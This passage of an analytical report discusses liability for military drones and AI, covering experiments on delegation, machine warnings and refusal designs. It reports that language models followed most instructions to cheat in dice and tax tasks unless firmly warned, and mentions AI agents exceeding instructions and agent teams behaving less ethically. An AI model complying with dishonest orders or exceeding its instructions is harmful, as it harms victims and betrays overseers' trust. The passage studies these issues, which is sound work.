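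Freeing operators from all liability would weaken their incentive to refuse unlawful orders. If the operator in the example became a better witness but refused only 10 percent of unlawful orders instead of 20, the attack would go ahead 90 percent of the time. A narrower protection could avoid much of this problem. An army could promise not to punish operators for honest mistakes they report promptly, as in aviation, but still prosecute them for deliberately taking part in a crime.

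The claim that commanders will want correction also assumes that they fear the consequences of being wrong. Those who do not may treat advisers as an obstacle. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the army and the air force, and said he did not want lawyers to act as roadblocks. An adviser can be dismissed for objecting, possibly by the person who most needs to hear the objection.

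### The machine as moral cover

Even an officer who is solely liable may feel less responsible when software recommends the attack. Filler calls this effect a "moral car wash". Confidence scores and validation steps come between the officer and the killing, so the decision can seem technically authorised rather than personal. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs), Elke Schwarz similarly warns that the label "responsible AI" can hollow out ethical thinking by directing attention to legal and technical requirements.

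In the model, moral cover weakens the restraint of the officer's conscience, which the earlier formula left out. Suppose the officer would find the crime as hard to bear as one year in prison and faces a 10 percent chance of a ten-year sentence. The officer will commit the crime only if the benefit outweighs two years in prison. If a machine's recommendation reduces the burden on the officer's conscience to 0.3 years, and halves the chance of conviction because a court may accept that the officer reasonably trusted it, the benefit only has to outweigh 0.8 years. Doubling the sentence would raise that threshold to 1.3 years, still well below two.

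Undivided liability can address the legal half of the problem. If superiors remove an officer for a wrongful strike regardless of what the machine recommended, the recommendation does not protect the officer's career. Criminal courts cannot go that far without punishing honest mistakes, but they can ask whether trusting the machine was reasonable. An officer who had seen it mistake buses for troop carriers would find that hard to show.

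The loss of moral burden is harder to repair. Filler proposes requiring commanders to understand a system's training data, blind spots and likely failures before they use it. By his standard, a commander who cannot explain when and why a system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. An army could test this understanding during exercises by inserting recommendations it knows are wrong, much as airport security services insert images of weapons into baggage scans to check whether screeners notice. Commanders who approved these recommendations would need more training or reassignment.

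Such a test would catch commanders who trust the machine too much, but an officer who wants cover for a deliberate crime would pass easily, because they understand the system well. The officer could lower the confidence threshold until the software marked the chosen house as a target, then approve the recommendation like any other. A record of who changed the threshold and when might be the best evidence against the officer, if someone outside the chain of command keeps a copy.

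## Experiments on giving orders to people and to machines

The incentive model used invented numbers for an officer's conscience, a subordinate's willingness to refuse orders, and the chance that others will blame the officer. Psychologists and economists have measured versions of all three in experiments, though with electric shocks, dice and small sums of money instead of weapons.

### Who feels responsible for an order

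People who obey an order tend to feel less responsible for the result than people who act on their own decision. If commanders felt the responsibility that their subordinates lose, that feeling would strongly restrain them, and liability higher up the chain would reinforce the restraint. But perhaps no one feels it, because the commander did not carry out the act and the subordinate did not choose it.

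In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) tested 36 women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. In one condition, the agent decided on each of 60 trials whether to give the victim a painful shock, and earned five cents for each shock, while the commander watched. In the other, the commander told the agent whether to give the shock, and both earned five cents.

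Afterwards the women rated how responsible they had felt. The average was 89 percent for agents who decided for themselves and 41 percent for agents under orders. Commanders averaged 81.5 percent, which was not significantly lower than the average for agents who decided for themselves.

A less direct measure gave a different result. When people cause something by a voluntary act, they tend to underestimate the time between the act and its effect. Psychologists use these estimates to measure the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of an action. In this experiment, a tone sounded a fraction of a second after the agent pressed a key, at the same time as any shock. Agents estimated the delay at 437 milliseconds on average when they had chosen freely and 487 when they had obeyed an order. Commanders' estimates hardly differed, averaging 477 milliseconds when they had given the order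 and 475 when they had only watched.

Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders may say they feel responsible because they know they ought to. A simpler explanation, they note, is that the agents moved a finger while the commanders only spoke, and the sense of agency depends partly on movement. In a second experiment the commanders also pressed a key, but this changed the interval they were judging, so the two roles were no longer directly comparable.

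Giving orders did not consistently make people harsher. In the first experiment, the women chose slightly more shocks as commanders than as agents (31.6 against 29.2 out of 60). In the second, a different group of 33 women chose fewer as commanders (31.3 against 36.3).

If commanders really feel like bystanders to what they order, their conscience restrains them less than their own reports suggest, and restraint has to depend more on the threat of a sanction. This would be true whether the subordinate was a soldier or a drone.

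### Ordering shocks through a robot

In a follow-up experiment, reported in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) had participants order real, mildly painful shocks for another volunteer, again at five cents each. In one condition a person pressed the button for them, and in another a simple robot did. In a third, the experimenter decided and the participant passed the order on to a person.

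| | Person presses the button | Robot presses the button | Passing on someone else's order to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks ordered, first study (38 people) | 24.3 of 60 | 24.1 of 60 | 24.6 of the 30 the experimenter ordered |
| Felt responsibility, first study | 81% | 82% | 56% |
| Shocks ordered, second study (48 people) | 22.5 of 60 | 22.6 of 60 | 27.5, when the experimenter ordered 30 |
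| Felt responsibility, second study | 76% | 86% | 56% |

These results count against the fear that commanders will order more harm when a machine carries out their orders instead of a person. In the second study, commanders felt significantly more responsible when they used the robot, and recordings of their brain activity showed a stronger response to the victim's shocks. Caspar and colleagues had expected something like this, because a commander can share responsibility with another person but hardly with a simple machine.

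The robot, however, only pressed the button the commander had chosen. It did not select a victim or recommend a shock, so it was closer to a rifle than to an autonomous weapon. The experiment therefore cannot resolve the worry about moral cover, which is that an officer may feel less responsible when software proposes the target.

The human subordinate was a member of the research team who always obeyed, so the design measured only what commanders order when they know nobody will object.

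The condition in which participants passed on orders provides some evidence about refusal. In the first study, 12 of the original 40 participants said they had deliberately disobeyed the experimenter on some trials, as did 13 of 48 in the second. Ten people in each study disobeyed to spare the victim. On average, participants in the first study blocked about 18 percent of the orders to give a shock. The similarity to the 20 percent refusal rate in the incentive model means little, because refusing cost these volunteers only five cents and they were not threatened with a court martial.

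Drone operators who attack on a superior's instructions resemble the participants who passed on orders, and those participants felt much less responsible than the commanders did. Caspar and colleagues did not test people who pass an order on to a robot. If the absence of another person makes them feel more responsible too, operators may be more careful than the 56 percent figure suggests.

### Whom onlookers blame

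Upward liability also depends on whether other people hold a commander responsible. If generals and juries blame the machine instead, a commander may have little to fear, even where the law makes commanders liable.

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, turned Robert Sparrow's example of an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers into a short story and showed it online to people in three countries. Their analysis covers 307 participants (103 Americans, 87 Japanese and 117 Germans). In the story, General Smith has sent the aircraft to attack an enemy factory. Half the versions had an experienced human pilot called Woods, and the other half had EMEX2, an autonomous system that could make its own decisions. Each participant read one version and rated the moral responsibility of General Smith and of either Woods or EMEX2 from 1 to 7.

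Participants judged the bombing equally wrong in both versions. They held the general more responsible when he had sent the machine, by 0.58 standard deviations in the United States, 0.70 in Japan and 0.73 in Germany, but still less responsible than the human pilot in the other version. They also assigned some responsibility to the machine, with an average rating above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany and near the midpoint in Japan. The combined rating for pilot and general was much the same in both versions.

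In this experiment, part of the soldier's share of the blame shifted to the commander and part to the machine, where it can't deter anyone. Kneer and Christen warn that people who misuse autonomous weapons could exploit this tendency by encouraging the public to blame the system.

The results may not apply to cases like the bus. EMEX2 committed a deliberate atrocity, which makes it easier to think of the machine as a wrongdoer, whereas the drone that destroyed the bus made a recognition error. The general in the story had ordered only an attack on a factory, and it is unclear from the ratings why people blamed him more for sending a machine. Some may have thought that sending a machine capable of such a decision was itself reckless.

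### Whether delegation reduces punishment

In another experiment, by the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher, a player could choose between a fair and a selfish division of money or leave the choice to somebody else. The players who stood to lose could punish either of them with real money. According to the summary in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), people were significantly more willing to delegate when punishment was possible, because delegating shifted the punishment to the delegate. But the delegates tended to choose fairer divisions, so fair outcomes were about as common as they were without delegation.

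Delegating did less damage there because the delegate could be punished too. If blame moved to a machine instead, the person who delegated would escape punishment and nobody would become more careful.

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested whether blame moves to a machine. The 149 participants at a German university each solved ten logic puzzles, then decided whether a stranger's bonus would depend on their own answers or on a delegate's. For some participants the delegate was another person, and for the rest it was an algorithm programmed to make as many errors as people did. Each participant was also the stranger in someone else's decision and could raise or lower that person's pay by up to four euros, setting the amount in advance for every possible outcome.

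Good outcomes earned similar rewards however they came about. In the algorithm group, people who had relied on their own answers received 85 cents on average after a bad outcome, while those who had delegated to the algorithm received 1.30 euros. Delegating to a person made almost no difference (73 cents without delegation and 83 cents with it). Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people avoid punishment.

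The evidence for this is modest. The 45-cent difference for algorithms only just reached statistical significance, and Feier and colleagues do not report a test of whether it was larger than the 10-cent difference for human delegates. Participants did not seem to expect the leniency. About 56 percent delegated to the algorithm and 46 percent to another person, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They mostly delegated when they doubted their own answers.

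Kneer and Christen describe their findings as consistent with this experiment, but the results partly conflict. The general in the bombing story received more blame for sending a machine than for sending a person, whereas in the puzzle experiment, delegating to a machine seemed to protect people better than delegating to a person.

One possible explanation is that Woods, the human pilot, chose to commit a crime and so drew blame away from the general, while a person who fails a logic puzzle has done nothing wrong and draws little blame away. If that is right, a commander whose drone makes what looks like an honest mistake may receive less blame than one whose drone does something that looks like murder. In the puzzle experiment, the person closest to the machine also received less of the blame, which is the reverse of a moral crumple zone. But that person had no duty to supervise the algorithm,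 whereas an operator usually does.

### Using the findings for and against command responsibility

Oimann and Salatino (2025), writing in the journal *AI and Ethics*, ask whether findings of this kind support extending command responsibility to machines. They see three reasons in favour:

- People readily treat machines as agents. American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their robots names and battlefield promotions, and mourned them when they were destroyed.
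- People hold a commander at least as responsible for a machine's crime as for a human subordinate's.
- Working with an autonomous system does not seem to weaken people's sense of agency when they make difficult moral decisions.

The second reason rests partly on a misreading. Oimann and Salatino write that Japanese participants held the general equally responsible in both versions of the bombing story, but Kneer and Christen found a clear difference in Japan as well. Japanese participants stood out because they rated the general above the middle of the scale even when he had sent a human pilot. The correction strengthens the argument. Oimann and Salatino also cite the finding that commanders who used a robot felt more responsible, which appeared in only one of the two shock studies.

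A commander's sense of agency falls when somebody else carries out the order, so a doctrine built on the commander's responsibility may not match what commanders feel. The ratings of the general also suggest that when a machine replaces a human pilot, some of the blame the pilot would have received does not shift to the commander. Oimann and Salatino distinguish responsibility for deciding to use a machine, which the commander clearly has, from responsibility for what the machine then does, which may not transfer completely. Calling the machine a subordinate could also give superiors a scapegoat and tempt them to use machines more often than they should.

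Oimann and Salatino do not think these objections rule out the doctrine. Courts do not acquit commanders for failing to feel responsible, and they should not convict them because the public wants somebody to blame. General Yamashita's conviction was controversial because of doubts about what he knew and controlled, not about what he felt. Oimann and Salatino also mention the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, who reply to the idea of leftover blame by arguing that the amount of blame a human pilot would have deserved is not the right standard for a case with no human pilot.

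This defence works for deciding who may fairly be punished, but less well for deterrence, because a threat affects people only through what they expect and feel. Command responsibility also requires a crime by the subordinate, and none of the findings establishes one.

### Instructions to cheat

The shock experiments held the subordinate's obedience constant. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) measured obedience directly and also varied how precisely people had to say what they wanted.

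The first two studies, with 597 and 801 participants, used a game in which people see ten die rolls and report the numbers. A reported six pays six cents and a reported one pays one cent, so lying is profitable. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others delegated the reports to a simple program in one of three ways.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant had to do | Share who stayed honest |
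|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report each roll | 95% |
| A program that followed rules | State which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program that learned from examples | Choose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest training data | About 50% |
| A program that pursued a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of asking for a lie. People have to spell out the lie to write the rule "if the roll is one, report six", but they can turn a dial towards profit without stating it. Part of the drop in the last row may come from the scoring, since any setting short of full accuracy counted as cheating. But the main results held when the researchers measured the size of the false reports instead, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

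This is probably the most useful finding for the design of upward liability. Officers often set goals rather than rules, such as destroying as many launchers as possible before dawn. An officer who lowers a drone's confidence threshold has also not told it to attack buses, and may not feel like someone who has. A law that punishes only intent or certain knowledge gives that officer a legal reason to stay vague. An army could reduce that advantage by requiring officers to record what a system must not attack and what error rate they accept, and by treating a missing entry as a breach of duty. Explicit rules would not remove the temptation, because a quarter of the people who had to spell out their instructions still cheated.

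In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for the dice game in ordinary language, for human agents and for AI language models. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for people and those for machines. A fourth study replaced the dice game with reporting earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross. Participants asked machines to cheat slightly more, wanting them to declare 82.9 percent of the income on average, compared with 85 percent for human agents.

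The human and machine agents differed much more in their behavior than in the instructions they received. People carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, depending on the task, even though complying earned them money. The language models carried out about 95 percent in the dice game and 60 percent in the tax task. Not all the other cases were outright refusals, since an agent could also cheat less than instructed. The gap remained when Köbis and colleagues gave people the instructions written for machines and gave machines those written for people, so the wording did not cause it.

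Together with the shock experiments, this suggests that machine subordinates may change what happens to a bad order more than how often superiors give one.

Superiors can also choose their subordinates. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let participants pick an agent based on its past reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. An officer who wants help with wrongdoing may select software in the same way.

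### What guardrails did

The researchers also added three different warnings to the models' instructions. They reminded the models in general terms that dishonesty is unfair, told them that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, or flatly prohibited misreporting. They placed each warning either in the background instructions set by a company or other deployer, or at the end of the user's message.

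In the dice game, GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating under all six combinations. The other three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, kept cheating in most cases unless the flat prohibition came at the end of the user's message. That combination also worked best in the tax task, where milder warnings in the same position often worked too.

These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are now several generations old. Their compliance rates are not estimates for current models, which may refuse far more or respond differently to warnings. The newer models among the four were not always more cautious, however, as GPT-4 was the oldest and the easiest to correct. Many military systems are not language models, and some, such as networks that only recognise vehicles in images, cannot understand an order well enough to refuse it.

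The effective warning came at the end of the user's message, where a commander's own instructions would go. A commander who wanted a crime committed would leave the warning out, so a defence ministry would need software that added it to every mission and that the unit could not alter.

### When delegation increases cooperation

Delegating to machines does not always make behaviour worse. Fernández Domingos and colleagues studied a game in which six players each start with 40 units of money and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120, everyone keeps what is left of their own money, so each player is tempted to let the others pay. If the fund falls short, the players have a 90 percent chance of losing everything.

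When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When they chose a program at the start to play for them, 13 of 15 groups reached it, as did 7 of 8 groups whose members adjusted a program to their own wishes. Groups that mixed people with programs succeeded 69 percent of the time, about as often as groups of people alone.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues think the programs worked as a commitment. A player who has chosen a generous program cannot cut back in the sixth round out of greed or annoyance with the others. The researchers also cite work by Celso de Melo, who found that people acted more fairly through machines, but were just as fair when they only had to write down all their moves in advance. The benefit may come from planning ahead rather than from the machine.

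There were so few groups that two more successes among the twelve human groups would have raised their rate to 83 percent, close to the 87 percent for those that chose a program. The players also shared an interest in reaching the target, whereas the cheats in the dice game gained at someone else's expense.

The finding still supports a point in favour of machine subordinates. A commander who decides calmly before a battle that drones must stay away from a hospital can keep to that decision under fire, when a frightened or vengeful soldier might not. Upward liability suits this use because it gives the commander a reason to choose the restriction carefully. But bad decisions persist in the same way, so if the commander has chosen an unlawful target, there is no soldier who might reconsider during the attack.

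### What volunteers and small stakes leave out

In the laboratory, a volunteer who gave a shock earned five cents, and the person who received it had agreed to mild pain at a level set for them beforehand. An officer may gain a victory or a promotion, and the victims may die. Greater harm could make people more reluctant to give or obey an order, but greater rewards and real danger could make them less reluctant. The laboratory results do not show which effect would be larger.

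Refusing was also easier than it is in an army. Participants could disobey a researcher or a stranger, lose a few cents and go home, while soldiers have to go on living with the people they have refused. The gap in obedience between people and machines in the cheating experiments could therefore be much smaller in a platoon, where people refuse less. On the other hand, the volunteers lacked the training in refusing unlawful orders that soldiers may receive.

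Most participants were civilians, and the 2018 shock experiments used only women, whose average age was about 22. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, a later study comparing military participants with civilians, notes that civilian volunteers may have more autonomy than people in the armed forces. Someone used to acting under orders may experience obedience and command differently. The people who rated General Smith were also not the generals who decide whether to reprimand a colonel.

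In most of these experiments, the person giving instructions knew exactly what harm would follow. The results therefore apply more to commanders who intend a crime than to careless ones, whose mistakes come from poor information, fatigue and time pressure. The logic puzzles did involve honest errors, but the victim lost only a bonus.

No experiment compared commanders who expected to lose their careers over a machine's mistake with commanders who did not. An army could make that comparison in exercises, although the officers would know that nobody could die. It could tell randomly chosen officers that a wrongful strike would count against them personally, then record how often officers in both groups checked a target or assigned someone to watch for notices.

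## Machine objections as a way to put commanders on notice

Engineers can build a machine to warn its commander when the evidence for a target is weak, or when an attack would break a rule in its software. If the warning reaches the commander and stays on record, the commander can't easily plead ignorance afterwards. Because the machine does not fear punishment, this arrangement relies on the commander's fear of it for deterrence.

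### From doubt to review

Five things have to happen in order for a warning to affect the commander's liability.

| Step | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The system detects a doubt | A measure of uncertainty, or a rule that the attack would break | The system is confident but wrong |
| It sends a query or warning | A working link and enough time | The enemy jams the link, or the drone fires a second later |
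| A person answers or overrides | Someone on duty with the facts and the authority to decide | Nobody is watching, or the person approves everything out of habit |
| The system keeps a record | A copy that survives the attack and that the unit cannot edit | The explosion destroys the only copy |
| Someone reviews the record | A reviewer outside the chain of command | The file stays classified or unread |

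Detecting uncertainty may be the hardest step. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the example of a ground vehicle whose sensor reports 95 percent confidence that it has found an enemy truck. The figure describes how well the image fits the software's model, which may not match the real world. In fog the software might mistake every vehicle for a truck, and an enemy could fool it with cardboard cut-outs of wheels. A machine that reports high confidence in a wrong identification sends no warning, so the worst errors may leave no objection on record.

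Warnings can also come from explicit rules. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes software that checks a proposed attack against a set of constraints. Each constraint includes a description in ordinary language, which the operator can read if the attack would violate it. "This target is beside a mosque" is more useful to an operator than "confidence 62 percent". But a rule against attacking civilian vehicles triggers no warning if the software has classified a bus as a troop carrier. Each constraint also has an on/off setting, so somebody could disable the objection.

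Designers must also decide what happens if nobody replies. If the bus drone's software had required an answer before firing, the drone would not have fired and the passengers would have survived.

### Arkin's responsibility adviser

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his Georgia Institute of Technology colleagues Wagner and Duncan designed a "responsibility adviser" to make people accept responsibility before a robot fires (*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, 2009). Before a mission, it checks the operator's authorisation and training date. The operator must then read and accept, one at a time, the rules that oblige the robot to fire and any prohibitions that have changed since the training. To launch the mission, the operator types his or her name.

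During the mission, the robot may fire only if a rule requires the attack and no rule forbids it. A human can override the software in either direction, but Arkin and colleagues deliberately make one direction harder:

- To stop an attack, the operator can act alone and at once, without giving a reason.
- To fire when the software forbids it, two people must enter separate codes, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator sees an explanation of each rule the attack would violate and must tick it off. The system then sends a notice to higher authorities.

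Arkin and colleagues also want the system to notify military lawyers and international authorities when someone overrides the laws of war. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that the message to military lawyers "hopefully would discourage soldiers from making illegal engagements". The team suggests it might be wiser to leave out the override for firing, so the system could err only by holding fire.

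An override would give prosecutors evidence they lack in the bus case. An operator who ticks a box beside "this vehicle appears to be civilian" and then fires has made a deliberate decision, and the record is strong evidence of what the operator knew. Arkin and colleagues treat the overridden robot as an extension of the soldier, who must accept full responsibility.

The design has had little testing. The team built part of it, and an experimenter playing an inexperienced user planned two missions with it. In one, based on a 2006 incident, Taliban fighters had gathered in a cemetery. The adviser correctly told the user that the fighters were targets but that the robot must not fire on them near cultural property. The team left it to later experiments to test whether such advice changes anyone's decisions. A tired operator might tick six boxes without reading them, and Devitt warns against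 letting ethical decisions become a box-ticking ritual.

### What a warning proves in law

The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda asked whether a superior knew or "had reason to know" of subordinates' crimes, which adds a third standard to the Rome Statute's "knew" and "should have known".

In the Čelebići prison camp case, the appeal judges held in 2001 that a superior "had reason to know" if information that would have put him on notice was available to him, even if he had not read it. The information can be general, such as a report that some of his soldiers are violent or were drinking before a mission. But the judges refused to convict superiors merely for failing to look for information they did not have.

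The warning does not have to call the conduct a crime. IRMCT's *Had reason to know standard*, a collection of rulings from the court that took over the two tribunals' remaining work, includes an appeal about the Rwandan radio station RTLM. A superior at the station argued that the information ministry had not called the station's broadcasts criminal. The judges found this irrelevant because he at least had reason to know of a "significant risk" that RTLM's journalists would incite serious crimes against the Tutsi.

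The "should have known" standard requires more of a commander. In 2009, ICC pre-trial judges in Jean-Pierre Bemba's case read it as a duty to actively find out what the troops are doing, whether or not any report has arrived.

The table applies the three standards to the notice the drone sent before it destroyed the bus, assuming the notice arrived in time for someone to act on it.

| Standard | If nobody read the notice | If the commander read it and did nothing |
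|---|---|---|
| Knew | Not met by the notice alone | Proves knowledge of a doubtful target, but not that the target was a bus |
| Had reason to know | Possibly met, if the notice was available to the commander and clear enough to prompt an inquiry | Probably met, if the notice indicated a real risk to civilians |
| Should have known | Probably met, if a competent commander would have had someone watching for notices | Met, if an inquiry would have revealed the bus |

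A notice on the operator's screen may not reach a commander in another building. Its wording also matters, because "low confidence" could refer to which model of troop carrier the drone had found, whereas "possible civilian bus" is hard to misunderstand.

Earlier notices may therefore be better evidence than the last one. Suppose the drone had sent forty low-confidence notices the month before, and video showed that twelve of them concerned buses. A commander who received a summary of those notices would have had days to change the settings or choose another route.

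Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and even a damning record cannot meet that requirement. If Spadaro is right that a weapon is not a subordinate, the three standards do not apply directly to what a commander knew about a drone. For now, the record would be more useful in a national court that accepts recklessness as a basis for liability, in an American court-martial for dereliction of duty, or to a general deciding whether to remove the commander.

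Warnings can also protect commanders. An officer who stopped the attack to check each one has good evidence of care. It is more troubling when an officer's defence is that there was no warning. If a system usually warns of doubtful targets, the officer can argue that it gave no warning this time, and a court may find it reasonable to have relied on that. The same error, a confidence estimate that was too high, then leads to the mistaken attack and helps to excuse the officer.

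### False alarms

Warnings lose their value if most of them are wrong. Suppose a drone identifies 1,000 vehicles as targets and is mistaken about ten. At a sensitive setting, it sends a notice for nine of the ten mistakes, but also for about 50 (5 percent) of the correct identifications. Only about 15 percent of the notices concern a real mistake. An operator who ignores all of them will usually be right, but may miss a warning that a target is actually a civilian bus.

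A less sensitive setting might catch six of the ten mistakes and send about ten false alarms. If operators properly checked three-quarters of those notices, but only a quarter of the notices at the sensitive setting, the less sensitive setting would prevent between four and five mistakes, compared with about two. An officer who lowers the sensitivity may therefore be trying to make the warnings useful, and an investigator would need data on earlier alarms to tell whether this was the reason.

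Hospitals have the same problem with patient monitors. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, reported estimates that 85 to 99 percent of alarm signals require no clinical intervention. It had received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents over three and a half years, 80 of them fatal. Staff who hear hundreds of alarms a day may turn them down or stop responding.

False alarms also weaken warnings as evidence. According to the Case Matrix Network's *International Criminal Law Guidelines*, prosecutors must show that the commander should have known "owing to the circumstances at the time". An officer could argue that those circumstances included 300 notices that week, all but two of them false. This is a fair point if the officer had reported the problem and asked for better software, but a weaker one if the officer only told the operators to ignore the notices.

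The developer may have the opposite interest. American contractors lose an important defence if they conceal known dangers from the government, so a cautious company might warn about everything it can think of. The company could then point to a warning on page 240 of a 600-page manual, and the officer who received the manual would formally be on notice of dangers that nobody had explained.

### The incentive to receive fewer warnings

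If each recorded warning makes a commander easier to punish, the commander has a selfish reason to prefer a drone that sends fewer of them, and so does a ministry that expects to defend its officers in public. They could buy a model that does not estimate its own uncertainty, raise the level of doubt needed to trigger a notice, or send notices to an inbox that nobody checks. Devitt similarly warns that people who supervise systems too fast for them to follow may avoid intervening, even when things seem to be going badly, because they could be blamed for it.

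Lawyers recognised a version of this problem long before autonomous weapons. ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* quotes the law professor Roger Clark, who objected to requiring actual knowledge because it was an invitation "to see and hear no evil". The "had reason to know" standard only partly addresses his objection. A commander who leaves a report unopened can be liable under it, but a commander whose drones never produce a report may have no information that would give them reason to know.

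A duty to seek information is a better answer. Under the "should have known" standard, a commander who switches off the notices cannot use their absence as a defence, and the change of settings becomes evidence against the commander. But prosecutors would still have to show what a proper inquiry would have found, which may be impossible if the drone recorded no estimate of its uncertainty and the attack destroyed its camera. The duty also does not cover the people who bought the drone, such as a procurement official who chose a model that issues fewer notices five years earlier, because they do not command the unit that uses it.

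Company law places a similar duty on people further from the event. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that, because incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions have been published, a deployer "knows or ought to know" that such harm can occur, even if nobody could have predicted the exact accident. It adds that directors must maintain systems that report serious risks to the board. One case it cites is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), in which Delaware's highest court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice cream company after a deadly listeria outbreak. The complaint alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, so the directors could not defend themselves by saying that no bad news had reached them.

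A comparable rule for armed forces would make it a breach of duty to field a weapon without a working way to flag doubtful attacks. It would apply to the ministry as well as the unit, and investigators could enforce it before anyone died. They could compare a sample of past attacks with the warnings the drones had sent, and ask the ministry to explain any model that made many mistakes but sent few warnings. The rule would still need an inspector whom the ministry could not dismiss for asking such questions.

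### Advance control directives

A warning is useless if no human can receive it, as with a submarine drone out of radio contact or a defensive system that must fire within a second. Devitt proposes that commanders make the difficult decisions beforehand, in a document she calls an advance control directive. She takes the idea from medicine, where patients can state in advance which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide.

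To write a directive, a commander would work with lawyers, engineers and operational experts in simulations. They could slow a cyber weapon's decisions enough for a person to follow them, or speed up a long undersea patrol so that people stayed alert. The directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the conditions and missions it is fit for, the commander's goals and tolerance of risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also require the system to keep records for a review after the mission.

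A directive could have settled in advance the question that nobody answered on the day, by ordering the bus drone not to attack if its confidence fell below 90 percent and no reply came within a minute. The commander would have had to think about unanswered notices while there was still time to assign someone to answer them. A directive that allowed the drone to attack without a reply would show that the commander had chosen that risk.

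Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is discouraging. Patients and doctors struggle to foresee how a real illness will unfold, and there is much evidence that advance care directives do not affect the outcomes that matter. War is at least as hard to predict. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, cannot change its mind, and that commanders can limit it to a few functions they understand. This is convincing for a torpedo sent to disable a particular ship, but less so for a drone searching roads for two hours.

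The signature also means little if the commander did not understand the document. In medicine, consent based on misleading information may be invalid, and Devitt argues that a commander who received only part of the relevant information could not be morally responsible for the result. A developer or ministry that withheld the test results on buses should then bear more of the blame.

### Whether a machine should refuse

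A warning leaves the decision to the commander. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, argue that future military AI should sometimes refuse. Their software would first authenticate the order. It would then check that the target is military, that the expected civilian harm is not excessive and that the attackers have taken feasible precautions, before comparing the order with other law and the rules of engagement. If a check fails, it can respond in three ways:

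- passive refusal, which tells the person giving the order about the problem and lets him or her give a similar order again;
- active refusal, which rejects the order at once but allows similar ones;
- preventative refusal, which rejects the order and blocks similar ones.

Armies disagree about when soldiers may refuse orders, so they would probably disagree about machines. Grimal and Pollard compare two officers who objected to the Iraq war. A German major refused to work on software that he thought would support the war, and in 2005 a court acquitted him because German law protected his freedom of conscience. The American lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy in 2006, and the court trying him would not hear his argument that the war was illegal. He left the army with an "other than honorable" discharge. Grimal and Pollard want machines to refuse more than the obviously criminal orders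 that American soldiers must disobey, but they would not program in the German standard of human dignity, which they consider too abstract to code.

Some see an advantage in machine objections because software has no job or family to put at risk by refusing an order, and fear of such risks is one of the main reasons soldiers stay silent. But the absence of risk also makes the refusal less informative. When a sergeant risks a court martial by refusing to fire, the officer can infer that the sergeant has a strong reason. A refusal by software indicates only that some value crossed a threshold, and after many false alarms the officer may not bother to find out which one.

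### Delay, deception and the right to decide

Commanders have reasonable objections to all this, most obviously that it causes delay. Grimal and Pollard accept that their checks could slightly increase the danger to a fighter pilot, and would skip the wider policy checks in a dogfight if necessary. An unmanned drone can usually wait longer because nobody is on board. Devitt adds that telling commanders how uncertain a risk estimate is may slow them down, because people dislike ambiguity. She cites research suggesting that practice with uncertain information beforehand helps them decide faster under pressure.

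The enemy can also exploit a cautious machine. If drones hold fire near ambulances, fighters may paint red crosses on their trucks, even though this is illegal. If drones hold fire until someone answers, jamming the link becomes an easy defence. Authenticating orders, as Grimal and Pollard propose, protects against forged commands but not against disguised targets. Whether a machine should hold fire by default therefore depends on the target. A ship's defences cannot wait for a reply while a missile approaches, but a drone hunting trucks can usually let a doubtful one go.

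Commanders also object that the law gives these decisions to them. Courts judge whether an attack was proportionate by asking what a reasonable military commander would have done, and reasonable commanders can differ. Software that blocks a lawful attack moves part of that judgement to whoever wrote its rules, perhaps years earlier. Grimal and Pollard compare their system to the anti-stall devices that correct pilots' errors. They acknowledge in a footnote that a malfunctioning device of this kind led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max. Two of those aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people, after software acting on faulty sensor data repeatedly pushed their noses down.

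This objection is strong against preventative refusal but weak against a recorded warning, because a warned commander can still attack and loses only the ability to claim later that nobody mentioned the problem. A design like Arkin's falls between the two, since it lets humans overrule the machine only if a second person agrees.

### A named safety lead

A commander may also deploy a team of AI agents, each with its own task, and any of them might notice a problem that falls outside all of their tasks. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents met business goals better than single agents but behaved less ethically. A later paper, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026), investigated why, and what would help.

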